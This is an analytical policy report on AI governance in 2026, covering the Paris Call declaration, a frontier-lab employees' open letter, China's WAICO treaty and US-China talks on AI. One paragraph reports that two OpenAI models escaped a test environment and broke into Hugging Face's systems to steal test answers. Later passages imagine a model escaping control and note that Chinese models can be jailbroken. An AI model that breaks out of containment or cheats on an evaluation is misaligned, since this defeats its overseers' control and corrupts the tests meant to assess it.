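Macron hosted another Paris Call, this one on AI, on 9 November 2026. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six countries as signers: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, four of which have their headquarters in the United States (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Hugging Face). The others are Mistral AI of France, Cohere of Canada, Synthesia of Britain, Black Forest Labs of Germany, Domyn of Italy and Sakana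 AI of Japan.

The declaration remained open to others. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI.

| Subject | Promise | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Developers will support tests by qualified independent evaluators | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
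| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to stop their models, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations within the developer's control |
| Incident alerts | Governments, researchers and developers will share information and early warnings | They will only explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Test results | Signers will publish findings in a standard format | Leaves out sensitive findings, without saying who decides what is sensitive |
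| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation | Covers concerns about "systemic risks" on reasonable grounds |
| Large-scale damage | Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible | No rule on who pays |

The signers also promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. This promise adds nothing in a country without such standards, although it sounds tougher than the others.

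The published versions differ on verification, which matters for any treaty. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the French president's office, include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, while the Canadian text does not. None of the versions mentions AI chips or compute, and the promised outside testing would not help anyone find an undeclared data centre.

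*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The text sets no common risk limits, such as a level of skill in designing biological weapons at which every developer would have to stop. It also has no deadlines, so a company could sign, do nothing for several years and still claim to be preparing.

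OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, signed the declaration. Google and Meta did not, and Nvidia is also absent from the lists of signatories. The United States and China, the governments with the most AI computing power, did not sign either, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting.

In July, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. Both companies later signed the Paris Call. An alert system might have helped them link the intrusion to the testing sooner, but only if it accepted reports from victims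 as well as developers, because OpenAI did not yet know what its models had done.

Governments have asked for more when they wrote a text without companies. In September 2026, 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The Netherlands published that call, then accepted testing "where appropriate" in Paris seven weeks later. The difference is probably partly because governments wanted companies to sign the Paris text. But the companies at least made promises of their own in Paris, while the September text was only a request.

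Google and Nvidia did agree to a softer text, the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles presented at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The Ditchley Foundation organised the confidential discussions that led to the principles, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). The principles call for human control and a fair distribution of AI's benefits but are not meant to prescribe a system of regulation, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

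The White House got the developers to agree to specific deadlines. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that they must set up safety teams and outside testing partnerships by the end of 2026, and internal controls and independent review committees by the end of January 2027. It isn't clear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, but the United States can withhold export licences and government contracts from these companies, which gives it far more leverage than Norway or Bahrain.

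### The employees' letter

Some of the demand for common rules comes from inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading developers published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that it had 1,224 signers and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

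The signers worry that AI systems will soon design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. They ask the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools to pace automated AI development (quoted in Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*). They do not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* says they want the ability to brake if necessary, and adds that they disagree among themselves.

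Their reasoning explains why a voluntary promise to slow down may fail. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race, but each would do worst if it alone slowed down. Both then keep racing unless each can see that the other has slowed. Governments could apply the same limit to both companies and check that they comply. Most methods of checking depend on AI chips, so the letter could help build support for chip verification even though it proposes no treaty.

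The letter sets no limit or date and is addressed to only one government. Critics of the companies can fairly say that it is easy to ask for a way to slow AI development until someone proposes using it. Anthropic had gone somewhat further in June, when it became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

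### Should companies help to write the rules?

Governments can't write good technical rules without companies' help. Outside scientists can't study a model that its developer keeps secret, and TSMC and its customers know better than any official how many chips leave its factories. Chemical companies helped make the inspection rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention practical. Companies can also make promises that their governments won't, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did in Paris when the United States did not.

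A company can drop a voluntary promise immediately, whereas a country usually has to give months of notice before it leaves a treaty. Companies that help draft a rule also have good reason to prefer one they already meet. For example, the Paris Call's promise on outside testing has to be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so it is unclear what a signer would need to change. Governments could reduce this problem by taking technical advice from companies in public and then setting the limits themselves.

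Civil society groups have less to gain financially than companies, but they usually have no vote. Canada's list puts four under a separate heading, including Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation, LawZero. The Dutch list leaves civil society groups out. CAIDP, an advocacy group, was one of ten organisations that joined a partners' community for the Hiroshima Process in October 2025, more than two years after the G7 started the process.

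Groups without a vote can still change a treaty. In the 1990s the International Campaign to Ban Landmines took part in the negotiations on the landmine ban, advised friendly governments on the text, and shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize. The campaigners could show what mines did by visiting people injured by them, but a group that wants to show that an unreleased AI model is dangerous needs access from the company that built it.

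The International Labour Organization (ILO) gives people outside government a vote. Each member country sends four delegates: two from its government, one representing employers and one representing workers. All four vote independently. The ILO adopts a new labour convention by a two-thirds majority, and the convention then binds the countries that ratify it.

An AI body could give governments half of the votes, companies a quarter and civil society groups a quarter. Under a two-thirds rule, governments would need some support from companies or civil society groups to adopt a text, and companies could not block one alone. Choosing civil society delegates would be harder than choosing workers' delegates, because most AI campaign groups, unlike trade unions, have no members to count. The body could set technical standards, such as how a chip should confirm its location. Governments would probably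 keep control of compute limits, since few would want a chipmaker such as Nvidia to vote on how many chips it may sell.

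## China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the US-China talks

A worldwide limit on AI training would achieve little without the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power. The UN can't impose such a limit on either country. In 2026 China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and invited every country to join. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI at their summits.

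### China's proposals from 2023 to 2025

China set out its general position in the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The text, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, asks countries to give development and security equal weight. In *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, highlights two other principles, that governments should respect one another's sovereignty over AI and that they should develop it as a global public good under the UN.

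In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI and development by consensus. China and Zambia also lead a group of about 80 countries and UN bodies that promotes help with AI skills and equipment. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a 13-point action plan in Shanghai and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), the plan called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance and covered safety, data standards and infrastructure, including compute. It treated compute as something countries should build together rather than limit.

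Basu sees these proposals as a sign that China, which used to spread its influence mainly by selling telecoms networks and surveillance systems, now also wants to shape the rules. American policy has made this easier. The United States left several international bodies on internet policy at the start of 2026, and its AI plan hardly mentions diplomacy except to oppose Chinese influence. Wyckoff adds that Xi promoted WAICO at the 2025 Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' meeting.

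### From 29 signatures to 38 founding members

Representatives of 29 countries signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres in the audience, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). The 29 countries included Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)).

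SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that these 37 countries have nearly half of the world's people and land. Their share of people is nearer 40% by current population figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of that. None of the other countries controls a tight bottleneck in the chip supply chain.

Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported that China's legislature voted on 6 November to ratify the agreement. Four days later, EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reported that China was the first of the 38 founding members to approve it. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force, so it still needed two more.

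### What the agreement says

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, examined the agreement article by article. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes: to make AI available to everyone, to widen cooperation on fair terms, to narrow the gap in access between countries, and to deal with AI's risks together. Article 3 restricts the organisation to civilian AI, so its work does not cover autonomous weapons.

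Under Article 3, WAICO will match members that need AI products with members that supply them, and help with training and skills. It will try to align members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, support joint research and open-source software, and work with the UN and other organisations.

Magliveras describes no purpose or function that mentions AI chips or compute. Matching buyers with suppliers could include selling computing time, but that would spread compute more widely, not restrict it. China made a more direct offer in a separate plan, which several ministries issued at the same conference. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists better access to computing power among the plan's eight areas. WAICO's members have no duty to carry out that plan.

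WAICO's two organs will be a Council of all the members, which will take decisions at a yearly session, and a Secretariat in Shanghai, which will carry them out. At least two-thirds of the members must be present at a session. They will first try to reach consensus and, if every effort fails, decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting. With 38 members, a session would need at least 26, and 18 of those 26 could carry a decision if nobody abstained. No single country could block a text the way Russia did in the talks on autonomous weapons.

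The voting rule gives China no veto either. China will still have more influence than its one vote provides, because it proposed the organisation, hosts the headquarters, and is offering much of the training and technology that members hope to get.

WAICO's threshold of three ratifications is low. Magliveras points out that it could start work with three members, two of which would make a quorum and could take decisions for the whole organisation. The founders presumably expect others to join quickly. A higher threshold risks delay. The Council of Europe's AI convention needs five ratifications, and more than two years after it opened for signature, it had only one.

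Members will pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, with some allowance for poorer countries. WAICO may also earn money from projects and accept gifts from companies and individuals. The Council must approve each gift, and no gift may distort the organisation's aims. Gifts from AI companies could still create the same conflict of interest as at the UN's scientific panel.

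Any country may apply to join, whatever its political system or record on AI safety, and a member may leave with a year's notice. Magliveras does not describe any duty to test models, report large training runs or admit inspectors. He suggests that the Council could later adopt binding guidelines without negotiating a new treaty. Members would probably resist, because respect for national sovereignty is part of what attracted them.

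Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, had published a proposal for a stronger WAICO, modelled partly on the IAEA, with authority to harmonise safety standards and monitor compliance. The signed agreement includes work on common standards, but according to Magliveras it gives no one the job of checking whether members follow them.

### What members hope to gain

Supporters see WAICO as a way for poorer countries to take part in decisions that rich countries have usually made. Six members of the RCC, a communications body for former Soviet states, also belong to WAICO. The RCC argued in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) that WAICO would help balance the interests of advanced countries against those of countries still building their digital industries. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation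 Organization* (2026) said more cautiously that China "portrays itself" as speaking for countries that are falling behind.

In his speech on 17 July, Xi also promised to train 5,000 AI experts from developing countries over five years, set up cooperation centres with groups such as the African Union, and give 30 countries access to an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, according to Vaknin (2026), in *WAICO and the Struggle to Shape the Global AI Order*. If the training places were split evenly among WAICO's members other than China, each would get about 27 a year. This could make a real difference to a small ministry with no AI staff, but it would not be enough to build an AI industry.

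The models themselves are probably a bigger attraction. Just before the conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked near the best American models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, adapt it and run it on their own computers, so a government that uses one is less exposed to a foreign supplier that raises its prices or cuts off access. Veronika Blablová's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026) notes that the United States briefly required export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models. That could make China look like the more predictable partner.

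Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download the companies' models. If China restricted downloads, WAICO's members would lose the main thing that distinguishes its offer from the American one.

### Few commitments, and worries about influence

Blablová thinks WAICO mostly groups together activities that China already runs with individual countries. Vaknin cites researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing who think WAICO's openness could make it distinctive but note that its budget and working methods are not yet settled. Basu wrote in May that developing countries had not backed China's new institution. Many have signed since then, so this judgement is out of date, although signing required very little of them.

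Other critics worry more that WAICO will succeed than that it will fail. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, argues in the CEIAS collection that training officials and setting standards gradually changes what governments regard as normal. He expects WAICO to spread the idea that states should control information, and its members to carry that idea into the UN. Basu makes a similar prediction about the UN and adds that a Chinese language model might censor material on the right to protest wherever people use it. Cronin, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, calls the whole strategy a "tech trap".

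The warning about dependence is less convincing for open-weight models than for telecoms networks, because users can modify a model and keep running it after a dispute with China. But Vaknin points out that users who build applications around one family of models will find it expensive to switch. And few governments could find every bias that a developer had trained into a model.

WAICO's support for open models is a more basic problem for anyone who wants to limit frontier AI, because nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it. Its members joined partly to get such models.

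WAICO could still be useful for safety. Blablová cites studies in which users could trick some leading Chinese models into ignoring their safety rules more easily than comparable Western ones. If WAICO encouraged better testing, countries that rely on those models would benefit. It could also help track chips if its members wanted that. Its members include Malaysia, whose trade figures suggest large-scale smuggling of AI servers to China. Malaysian customs records would make a chip register more complete, but China has no reason to propose such a register while American export controls make smuggling worthwhile.

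### Belonging to both groups

At least one country, Kazakhstan, has joined both WAICO and Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement about three weeks later. It can belong to both because neither requires its members to withhold anything from anyone. Kazakhstan has minerals that American companies want and a long border with China, so it has good reason to maintain friendly relations with both the United States and China.

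Vaknin, writing for an Israeli research institute, advises Israel not to join WAICO because membership could cause friction with the United States, on which Israel relies for chips. Israel joined China's infrastructure bank in 2015, but he argues that the US-China rivalry was milder then and that infrastructure loans mattered less to it than AI does now.

Belonging to both groups would become difficult if either began to control chips. Kazakhstan, for example, could not promise Washington that it would keep advanced chips from Chinese companies while sharing a data centre with them under a WAICO project.

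### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. On 26 September, after the Washington summit, both governments announced that they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence.

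A channel between the two governments does not by itself oblige either one to report incidents. If an American model broke into a Chinese company's computers, US officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, but they might prefer to say nothing. A notification system would need an agreed list of incidents, a deadline for reporting them and a named office on each side. It could start with incidents that both governments would want to hear about, such as a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks systems abroad.

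Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. This is the main result on AI from the meeting, and it comes from Bessent's spoken account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

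The first version would require a person to take part in each drone strike, while the second would let an officer approve an offensive and leave thousands of drones to choose their own targets. Even the second version would go beyond the two countries' earlier understanding on AI, which covered only nuclear weapons. But without an agreed text, each government can choose the interpretation that suits its military.

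The September commitments are firmer because both governments announced them, but they are modest and mostly concern communication. None of them limits what either country may build.

### Chips remained in dispute

The two governments kept arguing about AI chips while they talked about safety. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that export controls and AI chips were still major points of disagreement.

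Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence, and that Chinese companies were ordering few as they tried to build their own. He also said American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. If both governments think this way, they may share warnings about accidents but will not slow AI development together.

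In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen*, George Chen, a Washington consultant, suggested that farm trade was much easier to settle than AI or chips, and that starting there could build trust. It may, but the trade talks don't require either side to let the other check its data centres. The leaders were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

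### How two rivals led the way on nuclear weapons

The nuclear treaties are a precedent for starting with two countries. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals, and that summer they and Britain negotiated a ban on nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The talks took less than two weeks, and more than 100 other countries signed the treaty within months.

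The two powers then tried to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva, leaving the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it. Countries without nuclear weapons won changes, including a promise of disarmament talks, before the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. Washington and Moscow did not limit their own long-range missiles until 1972, nine years after agreeing to the direct link.

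This approach had two weaknesses. Agreement between the two strongest powers did not bring in every important country. France and China refused to join the test ban and stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. A deal between rivals can also leave out checks that both find inconvenient. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a ban on biological weapons in 1971, and the resulting treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly built the world's largest biological weapons programme.

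### What the same approach would need for AI

The incident channel resembles the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow. The next step might be a version of their 1971 agreement to tell each other immediately about any accident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Each government could report on those weapons because its own military held them. Most frontier models are held by private companies, and the US government can't report a model's escape if the company has concealed it or failed to notice it. Each country would therefore need a law requiring developers to report serious incidents to the government quickly.

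A first limit would have to be easy to check. The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty left out underground tests because the two sides could not agree on inspections, whereas tests in the air spread radioactive dust that other countries could detect. For AI, a comparable first limit might be advance notice of very large training runs, since satellites can find the data centres big enough for them. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is much harder to check, because the evidence is inside the other army's software.

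The two countries are also less evenly matched than the superpowers were when they limited missiles, since the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in numbers by then. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. China would dislike a freeze because it would preserve the American lead. An equal cap would remove that lead, which Bessent's remarks rule out for now. Limits on the size of a single training run would be easier to accept, because both countries could reach the same limit with the chips they have.

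Export controls complicate any bargain. China still wants American chips, so Washington could offer it more of them in return for inspections. It had no equivalent offer to make to the Soviet Union, which did not depend on American companies for its nuclear weapons. China will have less reason to accept as it replaces American chips with its own.

Other countries would then have to join. China could bring an agreed text to WAICO, and the United States could bring it to Pax Silica, whose members include the Netherlands and South Korea. Any rule on chip production would need those two countries. WAICO's members would want something in return, just as countries without nuclear weapons did. They joined WAICO for access to AI, so it would be hard to persuade them to accept a limit negotiated by Washington and Beijing alone without guaranteeing them computing time or models.

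The agreement would also have to outlast the people who made it. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". A later president could ignore an understanding that exists only in an official's account of a conversation. A treaty would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, which is difficult to get but makes the commitment harder to drop.
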